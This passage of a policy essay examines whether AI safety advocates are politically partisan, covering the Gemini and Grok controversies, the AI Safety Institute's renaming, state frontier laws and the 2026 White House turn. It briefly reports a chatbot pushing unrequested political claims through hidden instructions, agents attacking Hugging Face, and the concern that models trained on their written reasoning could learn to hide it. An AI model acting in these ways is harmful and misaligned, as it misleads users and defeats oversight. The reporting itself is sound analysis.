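Mowshowitz answered one of Krishnan's complaints well. Krishnan had urged safety organisations to engage with sceptics such as Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who expects AI to develop like an ordinary technology. Open Philanthropy had already given Narayanan $863,143 to build a test of AI's research abilities. Mowshowitz's answer about the forecasters was weaker. He said nobody else wanted to fund them, which may be true, but a sole funder can still shape a field.

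Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded more, agreeing that parts of the field had relied too heavily on very short timelines and very high estimates of risk, and that its forecasters had not always drawn on diverse enough expertise. He also acknowledged that AI safety had lobbied and been influential, "particularly on the previous administration". He added that some might say it had been too influential, and that AI ethics researchers had complained about this.

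Ethics researchers' complaints confirm that safety advocates had access under Biden, which is half of the accusation. But the complaints are evidence against the other half, that safety advocates accepted his administration's politics. Ethics researchers were much closer to Biden's civil rights agenda and would have had less reason to complain if safety advocates had simply been helping to carry it out.

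Ball had raised a similar question in Hyperdimensional a year earlier, just after the 2024 election. He called the safety movement "largely mood affiliated with the left" and wondered whether it could form narrow alliances with Republicans. He thought Republicans were better placed than Democrats to take major AI risks seriously, because they were less inclined to attach other causes to every policy. But he was asking what advocates would do next, and did not accuse them of having kept quiet for the sake of access.

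### Party or policy?

Party loyalty and worry about AI explain most of what advocates did under Biden equally well. Someone who liked Democrats would have worked with his administration, and so would someone who wanted a reporting rule and did not care who signed it. The informative cases are those in which the two motives would lead to different actions.

Alexander, for example, criticised Newsom, a Democrat, for vetoing SB 1047 in 2024. A year later, Mowshowitz partly agreed with industry lobbyists about AB 1064, a child-safety bill that California's Democratic legislature had passed. He thought the bill defined "companion chatbot" so broadly that it covered ChatGPT. It also required that a chatbot not be "foreseeably capable" of telling users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy, a standard that might be impossible to meet.

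In May 2026, while Trump's officials were considering an order on advanced AI, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit* described efforts on both sides of politics and observed that the administration and Senator Bernie Sanders shared a concern about how quickly models were improving. A partisan organisation would have looked for reasons to condemn the officials.

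Some advocates had also approached Republicans before losing any access. AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, wrote in *Making a conservative case for alignment* (2024) that its staff had met representatives of the House AI task force and senior congressional staff in the months before the 2024 election, partly to prepare for a possible Trump victory. The staff found many Republicans receptive once they had explained how little anyone understands about the inside of an AI model. AE Studio also wrote that the left had "all-too-often conflated existential risk with concerns about bias" and that the right risked dismissing all safety work as "woke AI".

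AE Studio had something to gain, since it was asking the government to fund neglected approaches to alignment and admitted that this was its own line of work. Its survey of effective altruists and alignment researchers was also useful to critics, because fewer than 2 per cent of respondents described themselves as conservative. The rest included libertarians and centrists, so they were not all on the left. But people in a field with so few conservatives could easily overlook how their allies' politics appeared to Republicans.

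Advocates are most open to criticism over the civil rights section of Biden's order. Ball and other critics of the administration complained about it prominently, while advocates said relatively little, although they had good reason to worry that it would put Republicans off. Their relative quiet is weak evidence that they agreed with the section, because lobbyists who get the clause they wanted seldom attack the rest of the document. It does suggest that they were willing to accept it.

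### Gemini and Grok

The best-known example of progressive slant in an AI product dates from February 2024. Google had just added image generation to its Gemini chatbot, and users who asked for America's founding fathers got pictures of non-white men and women in period dress. On 23 February, Google acknowledged that some images were "inaccurate or even offensive" (Raghavan, 2024, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*). The company stopped Gemini from making images of people while it worked on a fix.

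Gemini rewrote users' requests before passing them to the image generator. It often added words to vary the people in the picture, because image models otherwise tend to draw the most common version of a subject. For example, it might change "a doctor" to "a South Asian woman doctor", which is harmless, but the same kind of change is absurd in a request for George Washington.

Commentators disagreed about whether Google had meant to do this. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* judged the refusal to depict white people a bug rather than a policy choice. *Google Gemini's Woke Catechism*, published in From the New World, a newsletter linked to the start-up lobby Alliance for the Future, blamed deliberate "far-left" conditioning. It also concluded that the government had probably contributed, because Google's technical paper referred to Biden's executive order. That one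 reference is weak evidence. The order did mention discriminatory outputs, but it did not tell companies to change the race of historical figures. Google clearly wanted more variety in its pictures, but it had nothing to gain from showing George Washington as Black.

Mowshowitz published a two-part criticism of Google's Gemini within days. If safety advocates had been protecting progressive companies, they should have defended Google or kept quiet. In a passage quoted in the MetaFilter post *If It Ain't Woke, Don't Fix It* (chavenet, 2024), he explained why companies rewrite requests, then said that Gemini did "a crazy amount of this" in places where it made no sense.

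Others had objected to calling such features "safety". Yudkowsky suggested calling his own field "AI notkilleveryoneism", because people had started using "alignment" for systems that scold their users. In 2022, before ChatGPT, some effective altruists complained that companies presented content filters as safety measures. They warned that people annoyed by the filters would dismiss the whole field.

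A critic can fairly reply that a few writers do not represent a movement. Safety groups do not seem to have campaigned against Google over the images as some later campaigned against xAI. But many of them considered political slant outside their field, which reasonably explains why they said little about Gemini, provided they said equally little about the politics of Musk's chatbot.

Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 are a poor comparison with Gemini's images, because almost anyone would expect the posts' praise for Hitler to provoke a stronger reaction than inaccurate pictures of the American founders. Later complaints about Grok were also more serious. It generated sexualised images of women and apparent children without their consent, and outrage about that doesn't need a political explanation. Lawfare reported that French authorities searched X's Paris offices in February 2026, after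 Grok had generated the images.

A closer match to the Gemini case came in May 2025, two months before the Hitler posts, when Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. DiResta, who studies online propaganda, describes it replying this way to a video of a kitten playing in a sink. xAI blamed instructions that a rogue employee had added to the system prompt. As with Gemini, hidden instructions had put politics into answers for users who had not asked for it.

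DiResta discussed the two cases together, as did Neil Chilson, a writer who favours deregulation, in Out of Control. Chilson defined "woke AI" as a system that someone has deliberately manipulated to favour or exclude a political or cultural viewpoint. This definition covers right-wing manipulation too, and he called the Grok incident perhaps the clearest example yet. He also included the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, which refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Chilson is a counter-example to the idea that opponents of regulation notice only bias against their own side.

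From the New World, the newsletter that had condemned Gemini, is a more ambiguous case. In August 2024, it praised a new version of Grok as "far more flexible" with politically sensitive requests, though it called some of the pictures Grok produced distasteful. That could be a double standard, or it could come from the principle that a model should do what its user asks. The South African replies would test that principle, because no user had requested them.

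The White House did apply a double standard. Trump signed his order against "woke AI" about two weeks after Grok praised Hitler. The order cited Google's images of the Founding Fathers but did not mention Grok. Less than a week after Grok's posts, the Pentagon announced an agreement with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same ceiling as Anthropic's. Officials might have negotiated the agreement long before the posts, but the White House had time to mention Grok in the order.

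Mowshowitz condemned Grok's July posts as harshly as he had condemned Gemini's images. Some advocates treated the posts as a sign that xAI could not control its model. The same argument applies to Google, which had not wanted Gemini to draw a Black George Washington. An advocate who saw a loss of control in Grok's case but only a culture-war distraction in Gemini's would be showing the political bias that critics suspect.

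### Missing safety reports

Complaints about missing safety reports are easier to compare than reactions to offensive answers. Frontier companies usually publish a report on the tests they ran when they release a model. xAI released Grok 4 without one in July 2025, the day after the Hitler posts. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this reckless, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible. Both worked for competitors, as Barak acknowledged.

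xAI published a safety policy in August. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported that the company broke it almost immediately by releasing a model called Grok Code Fast 1. In 2026, after the rocket company SpaceX had bought xAI and was preparing to sell shares to the public, several safety groups wrote an open letter about xAI's record. They argued that it could affect how investors saw the combined company, according to WIRED. The signatories included Guidelight, Encode and the Midas Project.

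Advocates made comparable complaints about xAI's rivals:

| Company | Complaint | Who made it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | It released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. | The campaign group PauseAI, with 60 British parliamentarians | August 2025 |
| OpenAI | It was putting a shrinking share of its effort into safety, despite an early promise to do more. | Mowshowitz | October 2025 |
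| Anthropic, Google and xAI | They had not ruled out training models on the reasoning the models write down, which could teach them to hide it. | The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt; Mowshowitz | October 2025 |

Before they criticized Musk's company, Encode and the Midas Project were among the main critics of its chief rival, OpenAI, which subpoenaed them in 2025.

If advocates favour any company, it is Anthropic. Mowshowitz advised people in non-safety jobs at any other company pursuing superintelligence to quit, but he considered similar work at Anthropic defensible. He may think Anthropic is more careful, or he may be being lenient towards people he knows. Party loyalty is an unlikely reason, because his advice to quit also covered OpenAI, where politically active staff, like those at Anthropic, give mostly to the Democratic side.

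Musk is also an odd choice of partisan enemy for the safety groups that criticised xAI, because he has often agreed with them about the danger of AI. He backed SB 1047 a month after endorsing Trump, and in September 2026 he supported Amodei's call to slow down.

### Government pressure under two presidents

Masnick bases his accusation against the tech right on public statements. In August 2024, under Biden, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute test their new models early. The agreements were voluntary, and the institute could not block a release. In Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026), Masnick recalls Andreessen's warning that Biden's approach to AI "would impose tyranny far beyond anything" that communists and fascists had imagined.

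By May 2026 Trump's officials were discussing a formal review of new models, and some wanted the National Security Agency to help run it. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described this as reviving an idea that his own officials had once mocked. In June the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models and restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The host of the podcast Law, Disrupted listed these steps in an interview with Krishnan and asked whether the administration had "flip-flopped".

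Some opponents of regulation criticised both Biden and Trump. Adam Thierer had accused Biden of politicising AI. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), he said that the Trump administration's priorities seemed to have shifted to "first and foremost taking down Anthropic". He also warned about the treatment of "politically unfavored actors".

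Executives at frontier companies were less open about it. According to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), they told Politico anonymously that Trump's improvised oversight did more damage than anything Biden had proposed. Constantin presents this as a reversal by the industry that had donated heavily to Trump, but many of the donors were investors, so they may not be the same people as the executives. Andreessen had attacked Biden's policy under his own name, so the executives' anonymity may mean that people in the industry were more afraid of Trump than of Biden.

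Masnick mainly criticizes Andreessen and Horowitz. In Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), he argues that they wanted access and power rather than good policy. He quotes a July 2024 podcast in which they complained that Biden would not meet them, though they had met his chief of staff, his national security adviser and his commerce secretary. They had also asked at least six times, without success, to meet the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which was suing cryptocurrency companies. Trump had had dinner with them for three hours at his golf club and confirmed his plans for AI.

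The podcast shows that access mattered to the two investors, but policy may have mattered too, since they also explained at length what they disliked about Biden's approach to AI and crypto. Masnick says that Trump rewrote part of his platform after the dinner. In the passages Masnick quotes, the investors say only that they discussed the AI section with Trump and that he confirmed it.

Horowitz also said on the podcast that the government should regulate problems when they start to happen, a principle that could make his position consistent. He compared Biden's approach to banning cars because somebody might one day build one that nobody could control at 500 miles an hour. By this standard, he could defend the June export controls, because researchers had found an actual hole in Fable's safeguards. He would have more trouble defending a review of every new model before release, which is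 the kind of precaution he had objected to. But he could accept one without changing his principles if he thought the models of 2026 had become dangerous in a way those of 2024 were not.

Conservative media offer another example of the double standard. After Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative group opposed to online censorship, revisited Andreessen's claim that Biden officials had planned to limit AI to a few large companies under government control, and that start-ups were "not going to be allowed to exist". The article also repeated Sacks's point that Anthropic had since hired some of those officials. But if Biden officials were wrong to decide which AI companies could survive, the same objection applies to Hegseth's attempt to stop every defence contractor from dealing with Anthropic.

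*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (ABC News, October 2026) reported that venture capitalists and founders in San Francisco were delighted that Trump wanted the industry to police itself on safety. Their reaction to this easing of pressure suggests they still disliked regulation and had only been quieter about it when it came from Trump. It is therefore too strong to say that most of the tech right accepts regulation under Trump.

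Safety advocates could face a similar question about Trump's interventions. They had asked for government testing under Biden, and many objected when the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic. These positions are compatible, because Hegseth was punishing a company for the limits it put on its product rather than testing whether the product was safe. The export controls are a harder case, because officials acted on a security concern, as advocates had long said they should.

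Lobbyists talk to whoever governs or is about to, which could also explain much of this behaviour. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) described industry leaders who, a month before the midterms, were preparing for a Democratic Congress while still welcome at the White House. AE Studio had prepared for Trump in the same way in 2024. Andreessen and Horowitz said they had spent a lot of time with members of Congress from both parties. Safety advocates who visited Biden's White House were doing what nearly everyone with a policy to promote does, so their visits are weak evidence of their politics.

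### Evidence that would settle it

The known statements come mostly from people who write a lot in public, such as Mowshowitz. They disprove the claim that all safety advocates ignored progressive bias, but they don't show how the typical advocate behaved. To find out, a researcher could fix a list of safety groups and a list of paired incidents, such as Gemini's images and Grok's South African replies, before looking at what anyone had said about them. The researcher would then record which groups commented within a month, how harshly, and on what grounds. Raters could judge how serious each incident was from descriptions with the company names removed.

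The result could change depending on what each complaint was about. Suppose that 30 out of 40 safety groups criticised xAI and only 10 criticised Google, a gap of 20 that looks like political bias. If 18 of the 30 complained only about missing safety reports, and all 10 complaints about Google concerned Gemini's images, then 12 groups criticised the politics of xAI's chatbot and 10 criticised Gemini's images, which reduces the gap to two.

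Private records would be more useful than public statements for testing the accusation about government. Emails and comments on drafts of Biden's order could show whether safety advocates supported its civil rights section, asked officials to leave it out, or never mentioned it. Similar records could test Masnick's accusation by showing what Andreessen and Horowitz told Trump's officials about the model review in May 2026.

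## How have the accusations affected AI law and policy?

An accusation of bias can affect policy in four ways. It can lead officials to discount what a witness says, or determine who gets a meeting or a government job. It can make sponsoring a bill with the other party politically damaging. It can also shift debate from a bill's text to its supporters. But the Trump administration had other reasons to resist AI safety policy, including a dislike of regulation and a wish to stay ahead of China. A decision is evidence of an accusation's influence only if those other reasons don't explain the decision equally well.

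### The AI Safety Institute

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute under Biden in November 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025 the institute nearly lost most of its staff. Trump's personnel office had suggested that agencies consider firing "probationary" employees, who are mostly recent hires, and the institute was so new that nearly all its staff were probationary. The firings never happened there. Even if they had, they would have been weak evidence of hostility to AI safety, because cost-cutters were targeting probationary staff across the government, as Axios (2025) reported.

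In Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, Dean Ball wrote that many people in Washington thought the institute was helping to make AI "woke" or to censor it. He knew of no document from the institute that he would call woke, and he said most of its staff worried about catastrophic risks. The people preoccupied with bias and misinformation worked elsewhere in its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Ball, a critic of Biden's AI policy, wanted the institute to survive and get more money.

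Officials changed the institute's instructions before they changed its name. In March 2025, WIRED reported on a new agreement for the institute's outside research partners. The drafters had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills they wanted, and had asked partners to prioritize reducing ideological bias. They had treated safety and fairness as one subject, the confusion Ball described. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that by April, Trump's directive against ideological bias had begun to reach NIST's own scientists.

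In June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", though at his confirmation hearing a few months earlier he had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI (Fortune, 2025). But the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* kept most of the institute's work. Its staff would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. MLex's *New US AI center reflects change in branding, not role* attributed the new name to Republicans' aversion to the word "safety".

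In May 2026, a consortium of outside organisations that helps NIST with AI standards also dropped "safety" from its name. The National (2026) reported that the change reflected goals that now included innovation and adoption. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, much of the earlier work would continue. NIST was restarting a group on chemical and biological security, and another group would look for ways to counter misinformation.

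The accusation of bias clearly affected official language, since officials used it in both the new instructions and the announcement of the institute's new name. But an administration that wanted faster innovation might have chosen the new name anyway. Britain had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name four months earlier without accusing anyone of censorship. There is much less evidence that the accusation affected which dangers the institute tested for.

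The accusations may have mattered more for appointments. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department replaced Burns, who was still completing his paperwork, with Chris Fall, an official from Trump's first term. The department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that the administration pushed Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic.

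This is the best-documented case of someone losing a government post because of an association. Officials could reasonably have worried about letting a recent Anthropic employee judge Anthropic's models, but they knew where he had worked when they picked him. The objection may also have stemmed more from the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic, then two months old, than from anyone's views on AI safety.

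Fall resigned after a few months. By November the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and had no permanent director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it had stopped publishing its research, and that its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the government had asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. This arrangement might bring the centre more money and attention, but it also makes it easier for a president to suppress an inconvenient test result, which should worry anyone who shared Lutnick's concern about political interference.

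### Preemption

In the summer of 2025, Republican leaders in Congress tried to use a budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted to remove it once he had lost. But the moratorium failed because of Republicans. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee led the effort to remove it, mainly to protect children and her state's musicians. Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety* described people on the right growing nervous about a decade without any rules. The party's platform had linked AI regulation to "Radical Leftwing ideas" a year earlier, but that label did not keep Republican senators united behind the moratorium.

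Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025. At the start of the order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he accuses Biden of an "attempt to paralyze this industry". His stated concern was that some state rules were too burdensome or ideologically biased, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). He created the task force to sue states and told officials to identify state laws that require ideological bias or make models alter truthful answers. According to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he also made some federal money, including broadband grants, conditional on states' compliance with a national framework.

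The order's example of ideological bias is a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms. Trump argued that the law could force models to give false answers to avoid treating groups differently. That argument doesn't apply to a law that requires companies to publish safety plans, because such a law doesn't affect the model's answers. But officials could use the order's other powers against both kinds of law, so a complaint about AI ethics laws helped to justify an attack on frontier safety laws.

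The accusation was probably more a justification for Trump's order than a cause of it. The tech right had wanted a single national rule for years and Congress had refused to pass one, so Trump would have had reasons to sign the order even if Colorado had never passed its law.

Later events in Utah support this reading. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had introduced HB 286, which would have required frontier companies to publish safety and child-protection plans. According to PYMNTS, the bill also protected employees who reported dangers, and a committee had backed it unanimously. On 12 February 2026 the White House sent the Republican leader of the state senate a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called HB 286 "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*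 reports that officials had also been urging Fiefia to drop the bill. Fiefia told NPR that nobody explained what was wrong with it, according to Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026).

KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reported that Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, objected to the interference. More than 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump asking him to stop. The bill died without a vote. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah group that supported it, told Axios that the memo had caused "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it" (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026)).

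An opinion article in Deseret News (2026) pointed out that the White House had defended its order as a response to "woke" regulation in Democratic states, then used its influence first against a Republican bill in a Republican state. Its author also complained that Sacks had promised to leave child-safety rules alone. The complaint is fair, since HB 286 dealt partly with child safety and the White House did not offer to support even that part.

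Trump's officials relied on Republicans' reluctance to oppose the president rather than accusing Fiefia of left-wing bias, which would have been hard to do convincingly. Axios' *White House leans on GOP states over AI rules* (2026) described similar pressure on other Republican legislators who wanted AI rules, and Platformer named Nebraska and Tennessee as targets. So there is good evidence that supporting AI safety began to hurt Republicans politically, but in these cases the harm came from White House opposition and did not require an accusation of bias.

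### The state laws that passed

Three large Democratic-run states passed frontier AI laws despite the pressure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe what the laws require.

| Law | Signed | Main requirements | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Published safety frameworks, reports of serious incidents within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | January 2026 |
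| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Published safety frameworks, reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |

Democrats had such large majorities in all three legislatures that they could have passed all the laws without Republican votes. In New York, many Republicans voted for the RAISE Act anyway. The state Senate passed it 58 to 1 in June 2025. Since the chamber had 41 Democrats, at least 17 of its 22 Republicans must have supported it. The Assembly vote was 119 to 22. A legislator risks little by voting for a popular bill that will pass anyway, so this is weaker evidence of commitment than Fiefia's decision to sponsor a bill. But it suggests that state Republicans did not yet see frontier safety as a left-wing cause.

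Opponents accused the laws' supporters of bias. Sacks and Krishnan attacked Anthropic and its allies over SB 53, but only after Newsom had signed it. Think Big attacked Alex Bores's legislation as ideological, too late to stop his RAISE Act. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, insisted on changes that brought the act closer to California's law before she signed it. She appears to have been responding to companies' complaints about conflicting rules, since making the act more like a law that Sacks had just denounced would not have satisfied anyone worried about bias.

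The campaign against Bores, however, is a clear example of shifting debate from a law's text to its supporters. Leading the Future's advertisements about his old job at Palantir did not explain what the RAISE Act required. But the act was already law, so this shift had no visible effect on policy.

PYMNTS described Utah's HB 286 as similar to New York's RAISE Act, but the RAISE Act became law and HB 286 never got a vote. Utah's legislators depended on the goodwill of Trump's officials, while New York's had little to fear from them. As a result, the main state laws on frontier AI all come from Democratic states. Someone who looked only at where those laws passed could conclude that AI safety is a Democratic project, without knowing that the White House had stopped a similar Republican bill.

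### The turn of spring 2026

Trump's officials had spent more than a year mocking the idea that powerful models were dangerous. Vance had told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had complained of an "atmosphere of fear" in international efforts to govern AI. Yet by May 2026 the administration was discussing a review of new models before release. Platformer reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the government early access to their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic had already done.

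The main cause seems to have been a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos, which was very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic had given it to about 50 companies and wanted to expand access to 120, but the White House objected on security grounds. The National Security Agency was using the model to look for flaws in Microsoft's products. The Center for AI Safety noted that OpenAI had a model with similar abilities.

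In early June Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review, in which companies could give officials their most capable models up to 30 days before release. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order did not let the government approve or block a launch. But ten days later officials used export controls to force Anthropic to switch off Fable and Mythos, so they evidently had other ways to block a launch.

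Officials did not have to trust Anthropic, which Trump had called a "radical left, woke company" in February, to believe this warning about its product, because government experts could test the model themselves. For example, a Treasury official might think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model threatens the banking system, and give Anthropic's warning no weight. If the government's test would find serious weaknesses 80 per cent of the time when the danger is real and 5 per cent of the time when it isn't, finding some should raise the official's estimate to 64 per cent, whatever the official thinks of Anthropic.

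Staff changes also helped. Sacks left as AI czar that spring, and Krishnan was due to leave by the end of June. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had persuaded Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, to take seriously what Mythos could do to the financial sector. Wiles then helped reopen communication with Anthropic. Sacks might have delayed the turn if he had stayed, but the review went ahead even though Ryan Baasch, an official who shared his and Krishnan's views, was still pushing for preemption inside the White House.

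Some of the pressure came from Trump's own supporters. More than 60 of his allies signed a letter organised by Humans First, asking the government to vet all AI models before release. Populists around him were also warning that AI was becoming a political risk, according to ARY News' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position*. These supporters were better placed than Anthropic to make the case, because nobody could plausibly call them leftists.

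Events seem to influence officials more than political labels do when officials can check a danger for themselves and already feel responsible for preventing it. Cyberattacks on banks met both conditions. It also helped that Trump could describe the review as a national security measure, which let him respond without asking for a new law or admitting that AI safety advocates had been right.

Officials found it harder to accept that people could lose control of AI, even after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, that summer's incidents and a powerful Chinese model that anyone could download turned the industry's essays about superintelligence into an urgent policy fight. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finished its rules for the voluntary reviews in August but still had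 not published them in September. On 14 September, Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a hoax.

About two weeks later, he met the heads of the leading companies and agreed a safety pact with them. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as the signatories. Their promises included independent audits and stronger internal controls. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that in December the White House said the companies would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and set dates in January for control standards and reviews by their boards.

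Trump adopted outside auditors, which safety advocates had wanted for years, while ridiculing their main fear. He gave the plan no legal force, and the administration has not said how it will check that companies keep their promises. His hostility to "doomers" may be one reason for that, but his general dislike of regulation explains it at least as well.

Platformer also reported a worry that officials could use a review to block models they consider "woke". There is no known case of this, and the June order concerns cybersecurity. But the centre that tests the models no longer publishes its findings, so outsiders would have trouble noticing if it happened.

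### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

The attempts to discredit Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, did not stop members of Congress from responding to his warning. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that within a week, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their joint AI bill. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was about to introduce an AI "kill switch" bill, and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Two days after Coxon resigned, Gold (2026) had described senators from both parties preparing a safety bill in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, so some of this work must have begun earlier.

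There is no documented case of a legislator ignoring a witness because someone had called the witness a doomer or a partisan. The closest thing is a complaint by Ball, who wrote in 2025 that acknowledging what frontier models could do often seemed enough to get someone called a "doomer". If people in Washington feared the label, some may have kept quiet, and hearing records would not show that.

Despite the talk, AI bills stalled in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators expected none of the bills to move. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, including one that would require outside audits, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none had reached the House floor. The usual slowness of Congress before an election is a better explanation than accusations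 of bias, because so many bills stalled, including uncontroversial ones.

Supporters of binding rules also tried to show that they were not a partisan network. On 16 September a coalition asked Senate leaders for mandatory government safety standards, independent audits, and no preemption of stronger state laws, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories included the Center for AI Safety's political arm, progressive groups such as Public Citizen, and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies. But most of the best-known signatories were on the left or had no clear party, so a sceptic could still have made much the same accusation.

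By 4 December there were three major proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who tests models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (D) | Independent organisations | Requires approval before release |
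| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan (D) | Independent organisations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |

Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders. Its weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost at once.

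Only one of the five named sponsors, Maloy, is a Republican. She represents part of Utah, where the White House had killed Fiefia's bill ten months earlier, so she had seen the political risk of supporting AI rules. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, co-led the original FRONTIER Act but has not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking. Obernolte has long wanted federal rules to preempt state ones, and the revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place. That is a simpler explanation for his absence than AI safety's reputation.

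The lack of Republican sponsors will matter even after Democrats take over the House in January, because a bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate and then the president's signature. If the accusations make it harder to recruit a few Republicans, they could stop a bill that most members support, though no such bill has yet come to a vote.

In October, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Many safety advocates criticised the draft, including Bores, whose campaign Anthropic's employees had helped to fund. Sacks could cite the draft as evidence that Anthropic wants rules that suit Anthropic, but he would have more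 trouble explaining why the people he describes as its allies attacked it.

The Federal Trade Commission is investigating AI companies under its existing power against unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. If a company told customers that its model had safeguards that it knew didn't work, the commission could act without any new AI law.

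Anthropic's supporters have reason to be suspicious, given how Trump's officials had treated the company. But the commission also subpoenaed OpenAI, whose president was among the largest donors to Leading the Future, so political punishment is not the obvious explanation. No reporting on the subpoenas suggests that investigators asked about the political slant of the models' answers. That could change, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the commission to explain when its power over deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers. An official who considers progressive answers untruthful could try to use the same power against a company.

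## Do voters divide by party over AI safety, and should advocates take sides?

AI bills in Congress have few Republican sponsors, yet most Republican voters want the government to regulate AI. Safety advocates disagree about how to turn that support into law. Some think they must avoid looking allied with either party, while others think they need partisan allies and have been too hesitant to seek them.

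### What Democrats and Republicans want

Two-thirds of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October 2026 and 12 per cent wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Majorities of Democrats (74 per cent), Republicans (61 per cent) and independents (56 per cent) wanted more. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but Rasmussen Reports, a firm that conservatives often cite, found a month earlier in *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* that nearly two-thirds of voters supported government regulation. In July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* that voters in both parties backed a federal AI agency and government-designed tests.

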